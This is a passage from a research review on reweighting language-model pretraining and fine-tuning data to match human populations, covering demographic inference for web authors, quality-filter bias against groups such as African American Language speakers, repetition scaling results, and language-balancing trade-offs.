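The extra training had improved the answers to single questions, but it therefore reproduced combinations of answers less well than a prompt telling the model to answer as a group member. The model trained on Reddit posts also tended to exaggerate disagreement within groups, whereas the prompt often produced one stereotyped answer. The test used one small model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, and each correlation is based on only ten groups, some of which overlap. A developer could get more detail by having a model complete the whole survey many times, with each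 answer depending on the previous ones, and then comparing individual sets of answers.

### When a score measures how evenly a group is split

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, object that scores for similarity to a group partly measure the group instead of the model. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. The option labels biased every model's answers, and many models favored whichever option was labeled "A". Averaging over different orders of the options removed this bias, but the answers of models with only pretraining then became almost uniform, as if chosen at random. GPT-4 was the closest to the US population, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions.

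A model that answers at random, using no information about any group's opinions, will still seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If it answers "yes" half the time, it is 5 points away from a group that splits 55% to 45%, but 40 points away from one that splits 90% to 10%.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models with only pretraining best matched people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Of the groups in their categories (income, ideology and religion), these spread their answers most evenly across the options. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, spread their answers least evenly in their categories. The poor match for older people is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that they are missing from the training text.

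The objection does not rule out all such tests. Averaging over option orders can itself produce evenly spread answers, because a model that always picks the first option will choose every answer equally often. Three of the largest models also did not follow the pattern when the options were kept in their original order, and all the models are now old. But the underlying problem remains. Before any further training, the three models Liu and colleagues used chose the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, so the researchers did not treat those answers as opinions.

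To guard against these errors, a tester can shuffle the answer options and include a simulated model that answers at random. If the random model scores as well as the real one, the real model's score is little evidence of representation. The tester should also compare weighted and unweighted versions of the same model on the same questions and report how evenly each spreads its answers. Otherwise, weights that only made the model less certain would seem to bring it closer to every evenly divided group.

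## Assigning weights to pretraining text

To weight a sample, a survey statistician must know what counts as one unit, which group each unit belongs to, and how large each group is in the target population. For most web pages, a developer has only the address and the text.

### Persons, documents and tokens

A census counts people, a web crawler collects documents, and a language model trains on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training normally gives every token equal weight, so a 10,000-word essay has about 100 times the influence of a 100-word comment. If the developer weighted documents equally instead, the essayist could gain influence by splitting the essay into 50 web pages. To count people equally, the developer would have to divide each person's weight by the number of tokens they wrote, as the weighted DPO loss divides a rater's weight by their number of comparisons.

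This division produces far more extreme weights for text. If one person has published 500,000 words and another only a 500-word review, each word of the review needs 1,000 times the weight of a word by the first person. A developer would probably cap the ratio, but prolific writers would then keep much of their advantage.

The developer would also need to know which pages share an author. The available figures on concentration describe domains, which are registered names such as wikimedia.org. In August 2026, about 1% of domains held 29% of the pages with at least 500 characters of text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). But a company such as Wix hosts many people's websites, one person may write for several domains, and a Wikipedia article may have hundreds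 of editors. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), younger men produce a disproportionate share of training text, but the developer would need to know the size of that share to calculate a weight, and most pages don't give their author's age or sex.

### Text by organizations and machines

Much of the web has no individual author. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, classified 10.3 million English-language websites by how they describe themselves, and three quarters belonged to organizations. A copywriter, a manager and a lawyer may all have worked on a company's page, and the company has no age or sex to compare with a census. A developer could apply demographic weights only to individuals' pages, but would still have to decide how much influence organizations should have in total, which can't be determined from population figures.

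Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 30% on .com domains and 6% on .gov and .edu domains. If a 70-year-old uses a chatbot to polish a post, the result may express the author's opinions in the chatbot's phrasing. Giving that post extra weight would teach a model little about how 70-year-olds write.

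### Counting pages instead of people

Post-stratification works for web pages when the target population also consists of pages. To estimate the share of AI text, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls, oversampling the domains that other sites link to most. They divided the pages into cells by language, length, type of domain and the domain's position in the network of links, then weighted each cell by the number of pages it had in the crawl. They could count or estimate the size of every cell because Common Crawl's index lists every page it captured.

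If a developer used the same counts to make a small training sample match the archive, the sample would keep the archive's skew, which is what needs correcting. Visokay and colleagues describe the web itself as "not an enumerable population", so there is no complete list of its pages, let alone of its authors.

### Country and language as substitutes

A page's country is the easiest characteristic to compare with population figures. *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021) notes that the author of a page "may be unknowable", but that an address ending in .nz points to New Zealand. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, used these endings to compare 16.65 billion words from Common Crawl with United Nations population estimates. The correlation between a country's population and its number of words was 0.39, or 0.49 after adjusting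 the population for internet access. Post-stratification by region would give each word these weights:

| Region | Share of people | Share of words | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 0.09 |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 0.39 |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 1.7 |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 3.4 |
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 8.6 |

With weights for all 16 regions in the comparison, a word from South Asia would count almost 100 times as much as one from Eastern Europe. By Kish's formula, these weights would cut the collection's effective size to about 29% of its actual size.

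The weight of 3.4 for North America is misleadingly high. American websites mostly use .com, which Dunn and Adams had to leave out because it doesn't identify a country. A developer who applied this weight to everything Americans wrote would give more influence to a group that is already overrepresented.

*Mapping Languages* (2020) points out that researchers can cut down a large collection of text to match population figures, and suggests adjusting those figures for internet access. A country of 100 million people, half of them online, would have a "digital population" of 50 million. The adjusted figures help predict how much text a country produces, but using them as targets would give people without internet access no influence.

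Software can identify the language of most pages, but a widely used language is weak evidence of who the writer is. English made up about 30% of the words in Dunn and Adams's collection, including a good deal of text from places where English is not the usual language.

### Self-descriptions in AboutMe

Lucy and colleagues avoided some of the guesswork by using what website owners write about themselves. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for pages with "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio" in their addresses. They paired each with a random page from the same website, using the first page as a description of the owner and the second as a sample of the site's text.

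A web address with "about-me" or "bio" indicated an individual, and "about-us" indicated an organization. A classifier sorted the ambiguous addresses using features such as pronouns and the number of people named on the page. Its F1 score in tests was 0.89.

The researchers labeled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a version of RoBERTa to recognize the social roles people use to identify themselves. It should mark three roles in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother" but ignore "customer" in a sentence about somebody else. The model reached an F1 score of 0.90 and found at least one role on 78% of individuals' About pages.

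For location, a program matched place names to a geographic database, using the surrounding words to distinguish, for example, Alexandria in Virginia from Alexandria in Egypt. It then assigned each website the country the site mentioned most often. This method identified a country for 63% of the websites, compared with 10% for domain endings alone, and Lucy and colleagues put its accuracy at 91%.

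These labels are much better than a domain ending, but they would be hard to turn into population weights. They exist only for websites with an About page in English, and owners choose what to mention. A photographer has a reason to state their occupation, while an unemployed person may not mention being out of work. About 1.1 million of the websites mentioned work in the arts, design, entertainment, sports or media, far more than those fields' share of the workforce. People who mentioned any role mentioned 5.5 on average, which makes it hard to assign each person to a single weighting cell.

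### Whose pages quality filters remove

Lucy and colleagues built the dataset to study filters, which developers use to discard text they consider poor or irrelevant. They tested ten filters based on published filtering methods for models such as GPT-3 and Llama. Five score a page by how closely it resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia, one applies rules about length, repetition and symbols, and four check whether the page is in English.

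For most of the filters that produce a score, the researchers simulated two policies: dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and keeping only the highest-scoring 10%. If a filter treated all roles alike, every figure in this table would be 10%:

| Filter | Pages removed when the lowest 10% go | Pages kept when only the top 10% stay |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (as for GPT-3) | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
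| Resembles pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% |
| Resembles Wikipedia | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |
| Is in English (fastText) | Lighting designers 19%, production designers 18% | Christians 32%, Catholics 31% |

The rule-based filter removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewelry designers' pages.

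Subject matter explains much of this pattern. Filters based on links from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, while several filters gave low scores to lists of products. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on the five resemblance filters. The filters generally favored individuals over organizations, and nearly all of them did so even among pages on the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations can afford editors.

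The English checks had a clear geographic bias, although every page had already passed one such check before entering the dataset. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages included translations, and in others the software mistook foreign names of people, places or products for foreign text. Asian pages still received the lowest scores from all four checks after the researchers accounted for topic and length. A country's economic output was not significantly related to its pages' scores.

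### Filters and deduplication as weights

Filtering implicitly weights each group's pages by the share of them that survive divided by the share of all pages that survive. When the GPT-3-style filter drops the lowest 10%, home inspectors' pages have a weight of 0.67 ÷ 0.90 = 0.74. When it keeps only the top 10%, correspondents' pages have a weight of 0.38 ÷ 0.10 = 3.8. A developer who calculates demographic weights after filtering is therefore adjusting a sample that the filters have already skewed.

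A page that a filter removes has a weight of zero, and reweighting cannot restore it. The developer can give more weight to a group's surviving pages, but this works only if they resemble the removed ones. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) provides a case where they did not. The study examined African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in 12 open pretraining collections. A classifier identified AAL in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of the collections, and in 0.0009% of documents in one collection of educational pages.

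One of the collections, C4, excludes pages containing any word on a block list. Comparing it with a version made without the list shows that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier had labeled as AAL. The grammar of the remaining AAL also differed. Omitting "is", as in "he running", was the most common AAL feature before filtering but much less common afterward, so extra weight on the remaining documents would teach a model a distorted version of AAL. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove AAL than mainstream English.

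Developers can reverse some filters. GPT-3's developers kept pages at random, giving higher-scoring pages a better chance. If a developer records those chances, weighting each surviving page by 1 divided by its chance undoes the filter on average, as in a random survey. A fixed cutoff removes every page that scores below it, so the developer has to go back to the raw crawl to recover those pages, which may be impossible for someone who downloaded only the finished dataset.

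Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, gives each of n copies a weight of 1/n. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining mixes in which over half of the documents have at least one duplicate. Removing copies makes sense if one company has posted the same advertisement on 500 pages, but it also counts 500 people who have each posted the same petition as one person.

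### Weighting Twitter users by inferred demographics

The closest precedent for weighting text by its authors' characteristics comes from Twitter, where an account's posts usually come from one person. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2019) studied 6.06 million users in 2,041 US counties. It calculated how often each user wrote each word and averaged across users, so nobody gained influence by posting more.

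Other models predicted users' age, income, gender and education from their language. In tests on people whose characteristics were known, the predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.86 for age and 0.41 for income. Predictions were correct 90% of the time for gender and 62% of the time for education, which had three levels. Giorgi and colleagues compared the predictions with census figures for each county and weighted the users accordingly.

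They then used the weighted word frequencies to predict four statistics for each county: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health. These statistics came from official records and surveys, so the researchers could check whether weighting helped. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual figures in counties that the model had not trained on:

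| Weighting variables | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.640 |
| Age | Post-stratification | 0.487 |
| Gender | Post-stratification | 0.641 |
| Income | Post-stratification | 0.599 |
| Education | Post-stratification | 0.648 |
| All four | Naive post-stratification | 0.627 |
| All four | Raking | 0.541 |
| Income and education | Raking with three repairs | 0.676 |

Naive post-stratification fills in missing cell sizes by multiplying the margins, as if the characteristics were unrelated. Standard weighting by more than one characteristic made the predictions worse in all six combinations the researchers tried.

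They identified two causes. Models that predict from limited evidence produce values close to the average of their training data, so too few users appeared to be old or rich. The median predicted age in the typical county was 22, compared with about 29 in Pew's national figures for Twitter users. The few users who did seem old received very large weights. The cells were also too small, because some counties had only about 100 users to divide among ten or more age groups.

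The first repair stretched the guesses to match Pew's figures for Twitter users. The second merged neighboring groups until each had at least 50 users. The third smoothed each group's share of the sample:

smoothed share = (n + k × P) ÷ (N + k)

Here n is the number of users in the group, N is the number in the county, P is the group's share of the population, and k controls the amount of smoothing. For example, if a group makes up 20% of a county's population but only two of its 100 users, its weight is 0.20 ÷ 0.02 = 10. With k at 10, the value Giorgi and colleagues chose, the weight falls to 5.5.

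With these repairs, weighting by income raised the correlation for life satisfaction from 0.445 to 0.542, a 53% increase in the share of variation explained. The average increase across the four statistics was 17.8%, but the other three gained only 4% to 9%. The researchers also chose the settings that worked best on these same statistics, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. Weighting by age helped little even after the repairs, although the guesses of age had been much more accurate than those of income.

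*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used GPT-4o to read the profiles and posts of 1,054 users of X (formerly Twitter) shortly before the 2024 US presidential election and guess each person's demographics and vote. Cerina then corrected the sample with MRP. The estimates were right about the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.). Predicting the same winners as in 2020 would have been right in 45, so the method added information, but one election is a limited test.

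Both studies had advantages that a pretraining developer lacks. The researchers could group each person's writing by account, knew which place's population they were targeting, and could check their estimates against official results.

### How wrong guesses distort the weights

Suppose groups A and B each make up half of the population, but A wrote only 20% of the documents. A classifier identifies the author's group correctly 90% of the time. It labels 26% of the documents as A's: 18% that really are and 8% that are B's. The weights are 0.50 ÷ 0.26 = 1.92 for documents labeled A and 0.50 ÷ 0.74 = 0.68 for the rest. Weighting raises A's true share of the text from 20% to only 36%, even though the labeled shares are now equal.

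The same error rate weakens the correction more when a group is small. If A is 13% of the population and wrote 1% of the documents, the classifier labels almost 11% of the documents as A's, and weighting raises A's true share from 1% to only 1.2%.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them, much as Visokay and colleagues correct for the mistakes of AI detectors. In the first example, weights of 2.73 and 0.39 would give A half of the total weight. But the same documents would still be mislabeled, so about 44% of B's half would come from the tenth of B's documents that the classifier mistook for A's. These are probably unusual examples of B's writing.

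Wrong labels also blur the differences between groups. If 60% of A's documents and 30% of B's mention religion, the rates among documents labeled A and B are 51% and 31%. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives the bias caused by the common practice of assigning people the most probable race for their surname. In an example from *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), guesses of race from surname and location were 96% accurate for one category, but the estimate of its voter turnout was still off by 1.7 percentage points.

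Error rates also differ between groups. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that predicts age, gender and whether an account belongs to an organization, in 32 languages. Its F1 score was 0.92 for gender but 0.43 for age, even with only four age groups. The age score ranged from 0.28 in Bosnian to 0.73 in Slovenian and Welsh. Given photographs of faces, the program classified 99% of lighter-skinned women as women but only 86% of darker-skinned women, so weights based on its predictions would count one in seven darker-skinned women as a man.

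Keeping only the documents with the highest classifier scores can make the selection less accurate. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL to check documents from C4. The speakers found features of AAL in 45% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The speakers also judged 51% of the texts with real AAL features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. A developer who gave all this text more weight would also be giving more weight to spam and advertising.

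### The privacy objection

Unlike raters, who can decline to answer a question about their religion, people who write web pages can't stop a researcher from guessing theirs. A pseudonymous blogger may have good reasons to hide their ethnicity or sexual orientation. Lucy and colleagues mainly extracted what website owners had stated and did not examine race or gender, because few About pages mention them explicitly and guessing would risk mislabeling people. Newer versions of GPT-4o refused so many requests to infer users' characteristics that Cerina had to keep using an older one.

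To weight pretraining text by author characteristics, software would have to guess those characteristics for billions of pages. In defense of this, the guesses serve to describe groups, and nobody has to publish anything about individuals. Giorgi and colleagues, for example, planned to release county averages but no estimates for individual users. Even so, the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data about raters could also apply to guesses about identifiable authors, and asking all of them for consent would be impractical. Deleting the guesses after calculating the weights would limit the harm from a leak, but would not satisfy people who object to the guessing itself. Weighting by country, language or type of website is less intrusive, although the groups are much cruder.

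Some authors would also prefer to have less influence over a model. Lucy and colleagues note that people may not want developers to train on their writing at all, and Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAL without its speakers' consent could increase their privacy risks.

### Text by a group, about a group and expressing its views

Even a developer who knew who wrote every document would have to decide whether to give more weight to text written by an underrepresented group, text about the group, or text that expresses its opinions. If the group is Kenyan women, weighting by author would favor a Kenyan woman's guide to bicycle repair, even if it mentions neither Kenya nor women. Weighting by subject would favor a British newspaper's profile of female Kenyan runners that the runners didn't write. Weighting by opinion would favor a Nairobi charity's appeal that expresses what many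 Kenyan women want, even if a man drafted it.

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, make a similar distinction between who writes the training text and which words appear together in it. If texts mention male doctors and female nurses more often than the reverse, a model can learn the stereotype whatever the authors' gender. Balancing the authors would correct this only if women and men wrote about doctors differently. The distinction also affects how researchers judge filters. AboutMe measures whose writing a filter removes, whereas *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) counts how many mentions of men and women from Western and postcolonial countries it removes. A filter could keep most articles about a group while removing most of the group's own writing.

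A developer needs different population figures depending on whether the weights are meant to correct who wrote the text, whom it mentions, or what views it expresses. A census can supply the figures for authors, but it can't determine what share of sentences about doctors should refer to women. For views, the developer could use opinion polls, but people don't publish opinions in proportion to how many hold them. If 95% of customers are satisfied with their bank, most posts about the bank may still be complaints. Reducing complaints to 5% of the text would match the poll but discard most of the detail about what goes wrong.

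People may want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. Giving African American Language more weight in pretraining increases the model's exposure to it, but doesn't separate text the model should understand from text it should learn to write.

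## What reweighting pretraining text does to capability and values

Pretraining text teaches a model languages, facts and skills as well as opinions, so weights that correct the balance of authors change how well the model learns all of them. A developer would face this problem even if they knew who wrote every text and had chosen a target population.

### A group with too little text

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but wrote only 0.5% of the tokens in a corpus. Each of its tokens needs a weight of 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20, and everyone else's tokens need a weight of 90 ÷ 99.5 = 0.90. If the developer trains on as many tokens as the corpus contains, the model goes through the group's text 20 times and never sees about a tenth of the other text. The number of passes also depends on the length of training:

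passes = weight × training tokens ÷ tokens in the corpus

A developer who trains on a fifth as many tokens needs only four passes, while one who trains on twice as many needs 40.

By Kish's formula, the weighted corpus has an effective size of about 36% of its actual size, but this is only a rough warning. The formula describes the random error in a single average, whereas a model learns a huge number of patterns, and many of them, such as spelling and arithmetic, are much the same whoever wrote the text. The formula also gives 36% whether the group wrote a million tokens or a trillion, and regardless of model size, although token count and model size both affect how much harm repetition does.

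### What repeated text is worth

For several years, developers relied on a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, summarize its findings: up to about four passes over a dataset were nearly as good as new text, later passes brought meaningful gains until about the 16th, and the gains ended at about 40. The study's formula converts r passes over a text into an equivalent amount of new text:

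equivalent amount = size of the text × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1) ÷ r₁))]

The constant r₁ controls how quickly repeats lose their value. If r₁ were 15, four passes would be worth 3.7 times the original text and 20 passes would be worth 11.8 times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the formula has a ceiling, which in this case is 16 times the original.

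Newer experiments suggest that no single limit applies to every model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models trained once on more text. Tokens in the second epoch were worth 87% to 102% as much as new ones. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones was roughly

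2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24

This is about five epochs for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for one trained on 300. Repetition can also make a model worse, which the 2023 formula does not allow for. In about a quarter of the comparisons Chai and Xiong could make, the model trained for several epochs predicted new text worse than one trained on the same data once.

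*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also challenges a uniform limit on repetition. In its tests of a 0.3-billion-parameter model on datasets of 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens, repetition was more effective on the larger datasets.

All these experiments repeated the whole dataset. In the example, only the group's text repeats, and the other 90% of the training text is new. Sedova and colleagues tested this case in more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a limited amount of German, French, Swahili or specialized text with plentiful general text. Models with 101 million to 805 million parameters learned the scarce text best with up to 15 to 20 passes over it, because the new text kept them from overfitting.

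One case in the study is almost identical to the example. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German for the smallest model was 9.5%. At the study's usual training length of 100 tokens per parameter, that is about 19 passes over the German text. A weight of 20 is therefore feasible for a small model, at least if the aim is to predict the group's own text. The optimum does not account for what the model lost in English.

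Larger models overfit after fewer passes over the same text. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) drew 80% of the training text from a scarce source of 100 million tokens, which they repeated. When that source was Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes did better than eight for a model with 50 million parameters, but eight did better in all 12 paired comparisons for a model with 520 million. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes also fell with size, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to four at 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when the amount of text grew along with the model.

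The models in these studies are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the results don't establish a safe number of passes for a frontier model. But the absolute amount of text clearly matters. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a group with 0.5% of the text has 50 billion tokens, which is a large dataset in its own right. A group with 50 million tokens would be much worse off, even if it needed the same weight.

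In Chai and Xiong's experiments, models also learned less when copies came one after another or when the same number of repeats was concentrated on fewer samples. Giving every author equal influence would concentrate repeats on fewer samples, because the people who wrote least would get the largest weights. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorize text word for word, so the people the weights are supposed to help would face a greater risk that the model reproduces private details from their writing.

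### Balancing languages

The closest thing to survey weighting in large-scale pretraining is language balancing. Many developers sample each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to a power:

share of language l = n_l^α ÷ Σ n_k^α

Here n_l is the amount of text in language l, and the sum covers all the languages. If α is 1, the languages keep their natural shares, and if α is 0, every language gets the same share. Researchers often write α as 1/τ and call τ the temperature. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a model for Southeast Asia whose source text was 94.3% English. Its developers set τ to 1.21, which lowered English to 89.7%. They chose that share to match Meta's Llama 2, without regard to the number of people who speak English.

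The table below compares the rule with speaker numbers for five languages. Its first column uses W3Techs' estimates of the languages of popular websites in December 2025, and its last uses Ethnologue's 2026 counts of native speakers, with Mandarin for Chinese. Websites are a crude measure of text, but they are enough to show how the rule behaves.

| Language | Share of websites (α = 1) | α = 0.7 | α = 0.3 | Share of native speakers |
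|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 58% | 35% | 18% |
| Spanish | 9% | 13% | 18% | 24% |
| German | 9% | 13% | 18% | 4% |
| Japanese | 8% | 12% | 18% | 6% |
| Chinese | 2% | 4% | 11% | 48% |

Lowering α brings English and Spanish closer to their shares of speakers but moves German and Japanese further away. No value of α between 0 and 1 can give Chinese more than 20%, because the rule never moves a language with less text ahead of one with more. The rule pushes languages toward equal shares, whereas survey weights would push them toward their shares of speakers. To match native speakers, a developer would have to give Chinese websites a weight of about 30. Also counting second-language speakers would change the target to 43% English and 34% Chinese, so the developer would have to decide who counts as a speaker.

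### What language balancing gains and loses

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a model built mainly for Russian and English, compares several sampling methods on Wikipedia text. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. The UniMax method divides training equally among languages but caps passes over small ones, here at six.

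| Sampling method | English | Russian | Arabic | Bulgarian | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| τ = 1.43 (α = 0.7) | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.05 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| τ = 3.33 (α = 0.3) | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.88 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.15 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

The first step away from the languages' natural shares lowered perplexity by 8% in the language with the least text and raised it by about 1% in English. The stronger setting lowered it by 17% in that language and raised it by 14% in English. The Gamayun team kept the natural shares because English and Russian were its priorities. A developer committed to matching a population would have to use that population's shares, even if another setting had a better trade-off.

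In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found that flattening the shares of other languages can lower English scores even when the amount of English stays the same. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and varied only how the other languages shared the rest. The models scored about 50% on English benchmarks with natural shares and about 43% with τ at 3.3. The researchers suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which flattening cuts back. This explanation may be incomplete, because the two kinds of model predicted English text almost equally well when the mix had 25 other languages.

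Flattening also did more harm as the number of languages grew from 25 to 400. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of much of the text in very small languages, which flattening repeats many times. Giving any scarce group a large weight carries the same risk if much of the text labeled as belonging to that group is spam or machine translation.

Another experiment held the text in other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English until it made up 60% of the total. Performance in the other languages barely declined, although their share had fallen to 40%. Competence in a language therefore seems to depend more on how much text in that language the model is trained on than on that text's share of the total. Survey weighting adjusts the share, which is appropriate for an opinion poll but may not be when the goal is to improve a skill.

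*XDoGE* (Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to choose the weights for English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Basque text. The algorithm trains a small proxy model and gives more weight to sources that also help the model learn the others, with a minimum weight for every source. In one run, it raised Galician from 0.19% of the text to 13% and lowered English from 44.65% to 20%. English has hundreds of times as many speakers as Galician, so the original ratio of English to Galician text, about 235 to 1, was much closer to the ratio of speakers than the new ratio, about 1.5 to 1.

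XDoGE had mixed results for models trained from scratch, some of which were trained on the Galician text as many as 450 times. The better of two sets of XDoGE weights raised a 250-million-parameter model's average score to 40.50%, from 39.55% with equal weights for every language, but neither set improved on equal weights for a 900-million-parameter model. The method worked better for continuing the training of existing models. The next table compares XDoGE weights with natural shares for IberianLLM-7B, which has almost 8 billion parameters, by accuracy on IberoBench, a set of tests for Iberian languages and English.

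| Language | Natural shares | XDoGE weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.08 | 52.10 | −0.98 |
| Spanish | 48.70 | 50.46 | +1.76 |
| Portuguese | 54.01 | 52.94 | −1.07 |
| Catalan | 53.40 | 54.77 | +1.37 |
| Galician | 34.64 | 34.28 | −0.36 |
| Basque | 41.03 | 41.44 | +0.41 |
| Average | 47.48 | 47.67 | +0.19 |

The weights mostly moved performance from some languages to others. Galician, which had the least text, did not improve. Lacunza and colleagues think sampling weights alone probably could not improve performance in every language at once.

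### Weights chosen for performance

XDoGE is one of a family of methods that choose weights to make a model more capable. DoReMi, from 2023, was an influential early one. As Lacunza and colleagues describe it, DoReMi trains a small model and gives more weight to the kinds of text on which its loss is furthest above a reference model's. The developer then uses those weights to train a larger model. If DoReMi treated each group's writing as a separate kind of text, it would give a small weight to a group whose writing was easy to learn, even one that made up half the population.

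When a text's share of the training mix rises, the model trains on more of it, and the text also counts for more in each adjustment to the model. Earlier methods combined these two effects, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, changed only the second, by multiplying the loss. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the relative weight of the mathematics loss raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67% to 38.59%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose slightly, from 31.40% to 32.27%.

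Their automatic version, LARE, sets each weight in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the current loss, then rescales the weights to average 1. A kind of text with four times the loss of another gets half the weight. In a longer run with mathematics and code, LARE improved scores on all five benchmarks, by 7.84 percentage points on average. If a developer applied the rule to groups of authors, it would reduce the influence of people whose writing the model predicted poorly, such as speakers of a rare dialect. DoReMi might increase their influence, if the small model predicted their writing less well than the reference model did. Neither method would base the weights on how many such people there are.

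LARE's approach suggests that the developer in the scarcity example could reduce repetition by showing the group's text four times and multiplying its loss by five, which also gives a total weight of 20. The fading of weights described earlier is probably less of a danger here, since a model that sees most of its text only once can't fit all of it. However, Li and colleagues tested fixed multipliers only up to seven, and the larger ones eventually improved mathematics at the expense of general knowledge. They also weighted broad subjects, each with billions of tokens, so their results may not apply to a small group of authors.

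### Code, mathematics and science

Population weights would sharply reduce the influence of technical text, because few people write it. Suppose 1% of authors wrote all of a corpus's code, which makes up 15% of the tokens. If every author counts equally, everything those people wrote, including their emails and restaurant reviews, gets 1% of the influence in total. The code gets less than 1%, so its average weight is below 0.07 (1% divided by 15%). The same would happen to mathematical proofs, medical textbooks and legal judgments.

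Developers instead tend to increase the share of technical text. The Gamayun team, for instance, ended pretraining with 400 billion tokens richer in science, code and synthetic text, and found that this particularly improved the model's mathematics. Doubling the weight of mathematics helped so much in the experiments by Li and colleagues that cutting it by more than nine tenths would probably do serious damage.

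There is also little reason for the cut. A poll counts people equally because it measures what people think, but the validity of a proof doesn't depend on its author's age. People in underrepresented groups also use chatbots to write code or understand a diagnosis. Weights that gave them a proportional voice in the training text could leave them with a worse assistant. Population weights make more sense if a developer first decides how much of the corpus should be code, mathematics and reference works, then applies the weights only to the rest.

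### How much the weights would change opinions

No language model appears to have been pretrained on text weighted to match a human population, so the effect on a model's opinions has to be estimated. A simplified calculation suggests the effect could be small. Suppose 60% of the group in the scarcity example supports a policy, compared with 30% of everyone else, and the policy takes up the same share of both groups' text. Weighting would then raise the share of text on the policy that supports it from about 30.2% to 33%.

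A model that reproduced these proportions would change its average answer by less than three points, and this would take 20 passes over the group's text. Larger groups and sharper disagreements would produce bigger changes. The weights would matter most when nothing in the prompt suggests who is writing. If the prompt shows that the author belongs to the group, the model can draw on what it has learned about that group, and the group's share of the corpus matters much less.

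Two experiments described earlier are relevant here, although neither changed the original pretraining mix. Williams and colleagues gave a model extra training on Reddit posts and showed that a group's ordinary writing can change the opinions a model expresses. But they trained each version of the model on one group's posts, rather than on a corpus with a slightly different balance.

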